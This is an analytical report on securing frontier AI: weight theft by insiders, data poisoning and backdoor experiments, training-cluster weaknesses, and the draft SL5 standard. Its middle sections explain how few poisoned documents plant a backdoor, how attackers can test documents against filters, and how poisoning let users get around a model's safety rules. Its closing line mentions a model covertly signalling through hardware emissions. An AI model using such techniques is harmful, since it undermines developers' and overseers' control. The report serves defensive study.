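In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about AI. According to their indictment, he used his access as an employee to copy text from internal files into the notes app on his work laptop, then saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year from May 2022, he allegedly took more than 500 files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters. In the same period, he took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and founded another.

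In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that a government planned it. Ding's known resources were those of one employee with a login, and RAND puts such insiders in OC3.

Least privilege, which the Profile recommends under PS.1.1, could have reduced the material he could read, but he needed much of it for his job working on software for these clusters. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped the theft. If each PDF was one megabyte, the theft totalled half a gigabyte, less than the monthly allowance RAND suggests for a single researcher.

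An insider-threat programme, which RAND requires from SL3 and the Profile leaves out, fits this case best. Staff who regularly reviewed uploads to personal accounts would have had a year to notice Ding's. Google logged the uploads, and the logs later helped convict him, but according to the indictment the company found the early uploads only after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing.

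### Attacks that stay secret

The public record undercounts successful state operations, probably by a wide margin. TeamPCP boasted about its attacks because publicity helps with extortion, and Ding's case became public because prosecutors took it to court. An intelligence service that steals a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the victim may never find out.

Some victims also don't disclose attacks publicly. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI systems. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, from The New York Times. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the incident as a reason for closer government involvement.

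The lack of a public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened. It also means the known cases mostly test the recommended practices against criminals and insiders. A state would almost certainly defeat any measure that TeamPCP defeated, and might also defeat measures that stopped TeamPCP.

### How much poison a model needs

There are even fewer public cases of data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, describes one from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, and after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, users could get around the model's safety rules. The report relies on an account that Pliny helped write, so its evidence is not independent. But the method cost almost nothing and did not require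 access to DeepSeek's systems.

Controlled experiments give better evidence. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, and they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into it. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

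The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would take 260 million tokens, a large amount of text to get past a filter. In the experiment, the poison made up only one or two of every million tokens in that model's training data.

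The experiment is limited because gibberish is easy to produce and does little harm. It is unclear whether 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne add that later training might remove a backdoor planted in the first stage. But they also cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

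Newer experiments test attacks on the smaller datasets that companies use for fine-tuning. In one called Phantom Transfer, which Banerjee and Aarne summarise, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the finished backdoor would do. In another, on "inductive backdoors", the model learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from training data that contained neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of attack.

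### What this means for screening data

The Profile's check for poisoned data (PW.3.1) relies partly on filters, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be. They consider a model with five trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each, or 287,000 tokens in total, are enough to poison it. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million tokens.

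The better filter raises the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. An attacker could quickly generate that many with a language model, but getting them onto sites that the company copies would be harder and more conspicuous, so the filter does help.

The calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through. In practice a filter looks for patterns, so it may catch nearly all documents of one kind and none of another. An attacker who can test documents against the filter needs only 250 of the kind it misses. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to keep their filtering programs secret and divide knowledge of them between teams. They also suggest regularly planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has tampered with the filter.

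Filters also reject some harmless text. One that rejected 1% of it would throw away a trillion of those 100 trillion tokens and make the model worse. Human checks help even less. If the 13-billion-weight model's documents averaged 1,000 tokens, someone who read a thousand at random would have roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing one of the 250.

Controlling where data comes from is probably more useful than scanning it, though the Profile gives this task (PW.3.2) only medium priority. Controlling the source is hard for data from the public web but realistic for fine-tuning data, which comes from a few known suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne assume that an attacker usually needs inside access to poison fine-tuning data, but the Mercor breach suggests that an attacker could also do it through a supplier. The reports about that breach concern theft, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's data may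 also be able to change it.

### Three levels of protection against tampering

RAND's levels measure protection against theft, and Banerjee and Aarne want something similar for tampering. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. Or it might have a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The worst case they describe is a secret loyalty, where the model works towards the attacker's goals in many kinds of situations without any trigger. They think current models cannot do this but may be able to soon.

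They propose that NIST write a voluntary standard with three levels, using RAND's attacker classes. Level 1 would protect a model against tampering by criminals and insiders (OC3), Level 2 against ordinary state operations (OC4), and Level 3 against top-priority state operations (OC5). NIST would write Level 1 first and Level 3 last, once the necessary technology exists. The levels would be part of a standard that also covers theft, so companies wouldn't have to follow two competing documents.

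The standard would cover data provenance, records of model versions, access controls, approval by several people, and monitoring for insider threats. After release, companies would regularly check that the weights on their servers match a signed hash. This check needs few resources and would stop an attacker from swapping in a poisoned model. It does not work during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A company could save a copy after every step, but for a trillion-weight model with twelve-terabyte checkpoints, 100,000 steps would fill 1.2 million terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne accept that checking weights during training needs more research.

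Naming the attackers is a clear improvement on the Profile, but Banerjee and Aarne do not assign measures to the levels, so a company can't yet tell what Level 2 would require beyond Level 1. RAND's classes are also harder to apply to data poisoning than to theft. A thief has to get into the company, and better-funded attackers are much better at that. Poisoning public web pages requires no break-in, and an amateur can publish 250 pages as easily as a state can. The state's advantage is in finding out how the filter works and in having a use for the backdoor years later. For this kind of attack, the difference between protection at Level 1 and Level 3 may be fairly small.

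Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and leave ordinary criminals out of their main list, because tampering with a model earns much less than ransomware. This fits the behaviour of TeamPCP, which had malicious code on many developers' machines and used it to steal passwords. Banerjee and Aarne do include a company's own executives, who can often override security controls and have good excuses for unusual access. Requiring approval from several people is a weak defence against a chief executive if the other approvers all work for that person.

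### When a model does the hacking

AI models can now do some of the work of skilled hacking, although all these attacker classes are based on the idea that it takes skilled people. The Cipher Brief describes an evaluation in which a model took more than 246 actions to break into a simulated copy of Equifax's network. Hackers breached the real credit-reporting company in 2017.

A simulated attack can be easier than a real one. If nobody is defending the network, a model does not have to avoid detection, so its success does not show how it would do against a good security team. Such a test is closer to an attack on a company where nobody checks the alerts at night.

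Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests.

### Whether cheap attacks blur the line between criminals and states

Suppose a model could break into a well-protected company network without human help for $200 a run. RAND's amateur (OC1), with $1,000, could try five times, and its lone professional (OC2), with $10,000, could try 50 times. If the model could also find new flaws, it would do work RAND expects mainly from much better-funded groups. The budget and headcount in RAND's table would then be a poor guide to an attacker's ability to break into networks.

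An outsider would still need a model that doesn't refuse to help. They could defeat a model's safeguards, wait for someone to publish an equally capable model without safeguards, or steal the weights of one. The last possibility makes weight security more important than it was when RAND wrote its report, because a thief can use the stolen model to attack another developer cheaply and without refusals.

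However, many of a state's advantages don't depend on hacking skill. A state can have someone take a job at an AI company and work there for three years, or install a listening device in the server room, and a model can do neither. A state can also compel companies in its own country to help, intercept communications, and protect its hackers from arrest, a protection the two young men in Australia lacked.

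States would also benefit from cheap attacks. Trained staff are presumably one of the main limits on how many operations a state can run. If models did much of the work, the same intelligence service could attack thousands of companies, including many it would previously have ignored. A small developer could once reasonably assume that no intelligence service would spend a year attacking it, but assuming it won't be attacked would be much less safe if an attack cost only $200.

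Criminals and states may also share access. TeamPCP offered to buy any valuable access that its contest participants obtained, and the FBI warns that other groups are likely to use the stolen credentials long after the first attack. A state could buy such credentials through an intermediary. This is speculation, as there is no public evidence that a state bought any of TeamPCP's. But a company that finds criminal malware on its machines can't be sure that only criminals will use what the malware collected.

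Cheap automated attacks therefore narrow the gap between what criminals and states can do over a network, but narrow it much less for attacks through people and hardware. The network measures RAND lists at SL3, and perhaps some of those at SL4, make sense even for a company that expects only criminals. Guards, vetting and radio shielding are still mainly for companies that expect an attack by a state.

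### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages because they own the source code, can test it before release, and don't need to work in secret. In 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

Someone still has to fix each flaw after it is found, but a volunteer who maintains a package in the evenings can't handle hundreds of reports. Attackers with similar models may find the same flaws in the meantime.

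Formal verification could leave fewer flaws to find. Engineers state a property precisely and prove mathematically that a program always has it, and a small trusted program checks every step of the proof. This used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust the models because the checking program would reject a faulty proof.

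A proof covers only the property that someone has stated. For example, engineers might prove that a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does one thing at a time. Larger inputs could still crash it. But memory errors are among the most useful flaws for an attacker, and within those limits a proof rules them out even against a state. RAND's SL5 requires proofs for the most important hardware components, which would be more practical if proofs were cheaper to produce.

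Proofs like these would not have stopped the attacks described above. The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen token, Ding used his own login, and the poisoning experiments needed only text. In future, a registry could refuse any release without a valid proof. But to block malware like TeamPCP's, that proof would have to cover what data the program sends out, which is much harder to specify than the absence of memory errors.

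## Why ordinary security standards fit training clusters poorly

The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen token and the Google engineer used his own login. Both kinds of theft could happen at almost any company. Other weaknesses come from the way engineers build a training cluster. Ordinary security standards assume a building full of separate servers, with firewalls at a few important points and machines that staff can switch off for an afternoon. These assumptions are mostly wrong for a cluster during a training run.

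The most direct study of this mismatch is *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation surveyed widely used security standards for assumptions about network layout, enforcement and visibility that do not hold. It names seven examples: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 (for contractors that handle sensitive government information), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 (an audit of a service company's controls) and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The criticism is of security standards in general, and the examples do not include the SSDF or the Profile, so applying it to the Profile requires a separate comparison.

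The analysis covers only attacks by states and sophisticated insiders on data centres that train frontier models and have one owner and one user. Because it is a survey of standards, it can show that a measure is missing from them, but not how often attackers exploit the gap.

### Traffic too heavy to inspect

An ordinary company puts a firewall between its network and the internet, and perhaps others between departments. Each firewall inspects traffic and blocks anything suspicious. This works because the important traffic crosses only a few points and there is little enough of it to inspect.

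In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between accelerators. Cisco describes a small cluster of four servers with 32 accelerators, whose internal links each carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. Two terabytes of weights could cross one such link in 40 seconds. If 100,000 accelerators had one link each, together they could send five petabytes a second. Inspecting all of this traffic would take 50,000 devices, even if each could read 100 gigabytes a second, and any delay they added would slow the whole training run.

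These networks also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write directly to another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Security software usually runs in the operating system, so these transfers bypass it. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that accelerator networks lack the inspection points that existing standards rely on.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, points out that some companies now train one model across several data centres. An attacker could intercept the traffic between them. Encrypting that traffic would protect it but also hide its contents from the company's own inspection devices.

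A partial substitute is to record which machines communicate, when and how much, without reading the contents. Guo and Tomlinson recommend watching these patterns. This may be easier in a training cluster than in an office, because accelerators repeat the same exchanges millions of times, so an unusual connection should stand out. It would help much less against an intruder who copies a checkpoint along the route the training program normally uses.

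### One controller that leads to thousands

In a large cluster, the servers contain small controllers, called baseboard management controllers, that connect to a shared management network. This lets a few people restart and update thousands of machines remotely. An intruder who gets into the network can use the same connections, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation warns that one compromise here can cascade across a cluster.

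According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that the company AMI supplies to many server makers, could give an attacker full administrator rights without a password. The controller trusted requests from its own server, so an attacker elsewhere could forge part of a web request to make it seem to come from that server. The attacker could then replace firmware, raise the voltage until the hardware broke, or make servers restart endlessly. They could also use one compromised controller to attack others on the management network.

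Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On 25 June CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited, the first controller flaw on that list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a repair deadline of 16 July, which was binding on federal agencies. The repair was slow because AMI's fix had to pass through the companies that build AMI's firmware into their servers. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that some businesses were still waiting for complete patches when CISA gave its warning.

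Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it has an interest in making such flaws sound alarming, and it gives no example of an attack on an AI cluster. But a security team at NVIDIA, which makes most AI accelerators, also found serious problems in AMI's firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws and nine working attacks that the team developed without access to the source code.

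In one of these attacks, the team found valid usernames by measuring how long the controller took to reject a login, since it took slightly longer when the first letters were correct. A weakness known since 2013 then gave them a hash of the password, which they could use to test guesses offline. Once they had full access to the controller, they changed the start-up settings of the server, whose disk was unencrypted, and took over its operating system without having an account on it. The same steps on a storage server in a training cluster could give an attacker any unencrypted checkpoints.

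AMI fixed the flaws that NVIDIA's team reported, but replacing one supplier would not solve the problem, because other makers have had similar flaws since. *CVE-2025-12006* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a Supermicro board on which a specially made firmware file could get past the check meant to reject it. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* lists a flaw that lets someone with a valid login run code on Supermicro's controllers. *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module* reports that Cisco had to fix a flaw in its controllers' password-change function that could give attackers administrator access.

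The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that companies treat the management plane as their most sensitive class of network by isolating it, protecting the routes to the controllers, and monitoring it where possible. NVIDIA advises companies never to connect controllers to the internet. Isolation would have kept most outsiders away from the AMI flaw. It would have helped less against an intruder who already controlled an administrator's computer, because that computer needs access to the isolated network.

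### Firmware and software from a few suppliers

Accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own firmware, and a company has to trust all of it. Only a few suppliers make the specialised parts for AI, so a company that dislikes one supplier's security practices may have no other to buy from and can't easily insist on better ones.

Malicious firmware is particularly hard to remove. It can survive a new operating system and even a new disk, as Guo and Tomlinson explain. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that someone who rented a cloud server could leave malicious controller firmware on it that remained when the next customer took over. A developer that rents machines for a training run therefore has to trust the earlier customers too, unless their owner reliably checks the machines' firmware between rentals.

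The software that connects training programs to accelerators has also had flaws. Engineers often isolate programs in containers, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives those containers access to accelerators. To do this, the toolkit has to run some steps on the host machine as a container starts, with more privileges than the container should have.

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a mistake in how the toolkit handled these steps. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container could escape with three lines of code and gain full control of the host. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and many companies' AI services were exposed because they relied on the same toolkit. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* adds that the flaw affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator. Installing new versions of both fixed it.

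Another flaw in the toolkit became public on 1 July 2026. The program checked a resource before using it, and an attacker could change the resource between the two steps. This could let the attacker run code, gain more privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists all versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable and offers no acceptable workaround, so the remedy is to install version 1.19.1. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates the attack as difficult to carry out but gives it a severity of 8.3. AWS released the fix for its own version of Linux on 20 July, so customers who relied on that release were exposed for 19 days after the announcement.

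In a shared cloud, a container escape can expose other customers' data. The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis concerns single-user clusters, where all the containers belong to one company and an escape matters less. But if a researcher's container installs a package with malware like that in LiteLLM, a flaw in the toolkit could let the malware reach the host machine, where it might find other programs' passwords.

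The chips can have weaknesses of their own. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next user may be able to read what is left. Guo and Tomlinson also cite experiments in which researchers used Rowhammer on graphics processors to make models much less accurate. Rowhammer involves reading one part of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring parts change.

### The recovery file is also the model

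Large clusters have hardware failures every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Without checkpoints, a long training run would probably never finish. The training program has to be able to save a checkpoint at any time, and thousands of machines may have to load it within minutes, even in the middle of the night. But a security team would normally want a secret file to have few readers and a person to approve each access.

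The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. The standards also don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. An auditor who follows such a standard might therefore classify checkpoint storage with ordinary backups, even though it holds the facility's most valuable files.

The foundation advises companies to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. A company could combine protection and speed by letting the training program load checkpoints automatically onto machines in the cluster, but requiring two people to approve a copy to anywhere else. The program could also record a hash of each checkpoint when saving it and check the file against that hash before loading it. A mismatch would indicate either tampering or a storage fault.

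A hash doesn't help if an intruder alters the model before the program saves it. If the company discovers the change three weeks later, it can't trust any checkpoint from that period and has to go back to an older one, losing three weeks of computing. Keeping old checkpoints allows this recovery but also leaves more copies of the model to steal. A reasonable compromise might be to keep one checkpoint a week, encrypted, in a place that the training program can write to but not read from.

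Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique that reduces the need to load checkpoints. When one machine fails, the others repeat only the lost part of the calculation. Companies would still need checkpoints for larger failures, but an unplanned read of a whole checkpoint would be rarer and therefore more suspicious.

### Alarms in the middle of a run

Security teams in ordinary companies collect detailed records from every machine and search them for signs of an intruder. In a training cluster, the volume of traffic may make this impossible, and constant hardware faults make any records the team does collect harder to interpret. Some defective chips produce wrong results without any error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. If a saboteur made small changes to a calculation, staff might reasonably blame a bad chip and replace it.

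Even a justified alarm is hard to act on when investigating it means pausing a training run. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 costs $200,000 an hour, so a two-day pause costs nearly $10 million, far more than a bank loses by disconnecting one suspicious server. A manager with only a vague warning will be tempted to let the run continue, which gives an intruder more time.

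Installing security updates can also interrupt training. In May, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, warned that some security updates for NVIDIA's drivers may require administrators to restart programs or whole machines. A company may be able to limit the disruption by installing some updates during the frequent restarts that hardware failures already force, but it would still need a rule for updates too urgent to wait.

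The Foundation for American Innovation wants companies to write response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data. It also wants a common vocabulary for these events. Today, one company might record a tampered checkpoint as data loss and another as a software fault, and neither would realise that the same attacker could be responsible.

### Secrets that leak as signals

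According to the Foundation for American Innovation, data centre standards outside classified facilities rarely recommend enough protection against attackers who measure the signals equipment gives off.

In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Brass Gershovich judge that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks. Independent researchers can't easily check this, because chip makers keep their designs secret.

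An attacker would probably target an encryption key rather than the weights. If the attacker could recover one bit a second from the signals, a 256-bit key would take less than five minutes, while two terabytes of weights would take about 500,000 years. The attacker would still have to get the encrypted files by another route, but could then read files that the company thought were useless to a thief because they were encrypted.

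### What the secure development tasks cover

Several tasks in the Profile touch these gaps, though it covers some of them only by implication.

| Gap | Nearest task | Where the task stops |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | PO.5.1, separate and protect environments | It separates the cluster from other environments, but not the machines within it |
| Management plane | PO.5.1, least privilege | The AI advice covers training pipelines and the model registry, not server controllers |
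| Firmware | PW.4.4, check acquired components | The AI advice covers acquired models and data, not the firmware of accelerators |
| Container software | PO.3.2, verify the security of tools | The company decides how often to check |
| Checkpoints | PS.1.3, protect weights | A checkpoint contains weights, but the task sets no limit on copies or on how long to keep them |
| Detection and response | PO.5.3, monitor environments | The company sets the alert threshold and has no guidance on when to stop a run |
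| Emanations | None | |

The gap in coverage of the management plane is the hardest to excuse, because a training cluster is one of the environments PO.5.1 is meant to protect, and whoever controls its management plane can get around the protections in most of the other tasks. NIST could largely close this gap and the one on checkpoints by adding a few recommendations. That would not work for internal traffic, because nobody yet has a practical way to inspect it at full speed.

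### Adapting the old standards

The Foundation for American Innovation considers existing standards effective for the environments they were designed for, and many of their controls still apply directly. A training cluster needs strong logins and good locks as much as any other data centre. But developers currently have to choose between treating the cluster as an ordinary data centre and inventing their own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess.

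It proposes an overlay on SP 800-53, the approach NIST has chosen for its own AI overlays, which are unfinished. A company would start with the catalogue's controls for high-impact systems and document where accelerator or management networks need something different. For example, where a control calls for inspecting traffic at internal boundaries, an overlay could accept a record of connections within the accelerator network and require full inspection of everything that leaves the cluster. Auditors already know the catalogue, so this should be quicker than starting again, although an overlay can't require measures that haven't been developed yet.

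In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson take a similar approach, starting from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, including an overlay, and examining how AI data centres differ. They confirm that no established standards exist specifically for AI data centre security. Unlike the Foundation for American Innovation, they include data centres used to answer users' questions and those that several customers share. They leave buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project.

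The draft on which NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 still makes quite general recommendations, such as logging more activity and requiring a person's approval before a model goes into use. It is also too confident that zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model. If that component is the controller of the server that stores the checkpoints, requiring proof of identity at every other access point may not help much. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes a workshop held as part of the same effort.

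Some reports put less emphasis on what is new. According to SecurityWeek, Lava Labs' report *Top 10 Data Center and AI Infrastructure Security Risks* finds that ordinary and AI data centres have largely similar risks, but that AI changes how easily attackers can exploit them and how far the damage spreads. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends applying existing research and standards within a framework of six layers, from hardware to geopolitics. The controller flaws partly support this view. They also affected ordinary servers, and a company that had followed standard advice on isolating and updating its controllers would have been much safer.

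### A standard in phases

IAPS drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security to propose a separate standard for AI data centres. The standard would begin with current best practices and later add levels strong enough to resist sophisticated states. The technology for full protection against states isn't ready, and waiting for it would leave the clusters now under construction without any standard.

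Governments could require a given security level when they buy computing services or approve chip exports. A company could also use its level to show investors, insurers and customers how secure it is. IAPS expects private companies to spend too little on security otherwise, because others bear much of the harm from a theft. It admits that foreign attackers often break into high-security government systems, so even the top level would not guarantee protection against them.

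IAPS also wants governments to pay for research into three neglected problems: keeping chips from leaking signals, securing the hardware supply chain, and preventing the removal of model weights. It suggests that DARPA, the US military research agency, add two programme managers, one for AI hardware and one for physical supply chains. An overlay has no equivalent to this research programme, but the two proposals are otherwise compatible, and the first phase of the IAPS standard could be an overlay on SP 800-53.

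IAPS also makes recommendations about suppliers and wants AI companies and governments to tell each other about attacks and near misses. OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the intruder was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had more evidence.

IAPS also recommends moving the production of important components out of China, to prevent tampering before installation and to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China would delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. A sabotaged data centre might then stay offline for lack of parts. This is probably the slowest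 of the four recommendations to carry out, because new factories take years to build.

### Cost and delay

In a report on how governments and industry might strengthen AI security, RAND warns that overly stringent requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. The concern about small firms is weaker for a standard that covers only clusters that train frontier models than for one that covers every data centre, because small firms cannot afford 100,000 accelerators.

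A common standard might even save time. A developer that builds in three states would presumably rather satisfy one set of security rules than several. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for one streamlined federal framework, partly to reduce barriers to building more data centres. According to the report, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on them.

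IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Capital spending by the American companies that run AI data centres rose by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and they plan to spend far more. The longer they build without a standard, the more buildings may need expensive changes.

Some defences may be affordable even after a data centre is built. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that component prices are no obstacle to protecting an existing data centre against leaking signals. Those prices exclude the cost of interrupting work to install the defences and of inspecting them afterwards, which could be much higher.

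The greater burden may be on how people work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says companies could already use proven technology to build highly secure data centres for running finished models. These would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and trials. Training would be harder to do in such a building because researchers constantly change their software and need to see the results.

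## A draft standard for stopping the most capable states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group at the Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to design data centres where a company could train and study a model without losing it to a foreign intelligence service. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, named after the top level of RAND's scale. The Task Force starts from the attacker described at that level and works out what would be needed to stop it, whereas the Profile leaves each company to guess who might attack it.

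### Who wrote the draft and what it leaves for later

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the Task Force and wrote the draft with four colleagues. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described a group of about 40 people that hoped to make SL5 possible within three years. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. They contributed as individuals and don't necessarily endorse the contents, so their involvement doesn't show which companies would adopt the standard.

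The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, years it chose because of the progress it expects in AI. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet. If it also wanted to sell access, it would need a second copy of the weights on ordinary servers, where the draft's protections would not apply.

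The draft is broader than RAND's 2024 study because it covers tampering and sabotage as well as theft. It also covers research secrets that would help a rival build a similar model. But each company decides for itself which of its models are capable enough to need SL5, and a company that sets the threshold too high could leave a very valuable model outside the standard.

Version 0.1 contains only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as special buildings, new chips and a vetting programme. It is an overlay on NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. The Task Force chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay lists only what is new. For example, the catalogue includes a control for rescreening staff but leaves the interval blank, and the draft sets it at 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. Meeting version 0.1 would not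 bring a company to SL5, which also needs many ordinary controls. Later versions are supposed to add these, starting from the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

Progress since March looks modest. The Task Force updated the text on 4 June but kept the version number at 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

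### A network with no way out

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all work on protected models to take place on an "SL5 network", which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network can cover several buildings, including offices far from the data centre. It contains one or more weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network and the only places that may hold the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all require the weights, so they happen in an enclave. Researchers, their other tools and less sensitive models stay in the rest of the SL5 network.

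An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. To get onto the list, a program has to pass tests suited to an attack by a state, and the company then signs it cryptographically. The draft bans interactive coding in enclaves. Interactive coding is the usual way of working in AI research, where someone types a few lines, looks at the result and types a few more.

The rules for the wider network are looser, mainly so that AI models can do research there. A protected model in an enclave might write the code for an experiment and send it to the wider network, where it runs on a confined machine before anyone has fully reviewed it. If the code is malicious, it has few privileges and cannot reach any weights. Malware like that in the LiteLLM packages could still get into this network if reviewers missed it, but without an internet connection it could not send out the passwords it collected.

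The draft requires traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. An attacker who finds a flaw in one device, or persuades its maker to add one, must still get past the other. The idea comes from the NSA, which calls it the "Rule of Two". It works less well if both devices contain the same faulty chip or use the same software library, which the draft doesn't prohibit. Cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of the secure area must also run through hardened or alarmed conduits, even though the traffic is encrypted. The US government's secure facilities need such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

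### Chips that shut out their host

An accelerator normally receives its work from its host, the server's ordinary processor and operating system. The host can read the accelerator's memory, so an intruder who controls the host can read the weights stored there.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reverses this relationship. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. The host cannot override the block, even with full administrator rights. Accelerators also encrypt what they send to one another, and each can use a secret key built in at the factory to prove its identity and show that it is running authorised firmware.

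Signed programs that are harmless alone can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose one approved program copies a block of weights into a buffer for checking, and another sends the contents of a buffer to a researcher. An intruder who controls the host could leak the weights by running the first program and then the second. The Task Force suggests two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could check that programs run only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the company could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or together. The second approach would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the company's software more complicated.

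Current chips don't meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the separation from the host depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. Security features have to be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its supplier years earlier. The Task Force lists whether suitable chips will arrive in time as an open question.

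### Shielded rooms and vetted staff

The rules for buildings come from the standards for rooms where US intelligence staff handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. The room has no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The room is shielded against radio signals, and racks that hold protected models need a further shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, so one ten-billionth of their power gets out. The Task Force wants this partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

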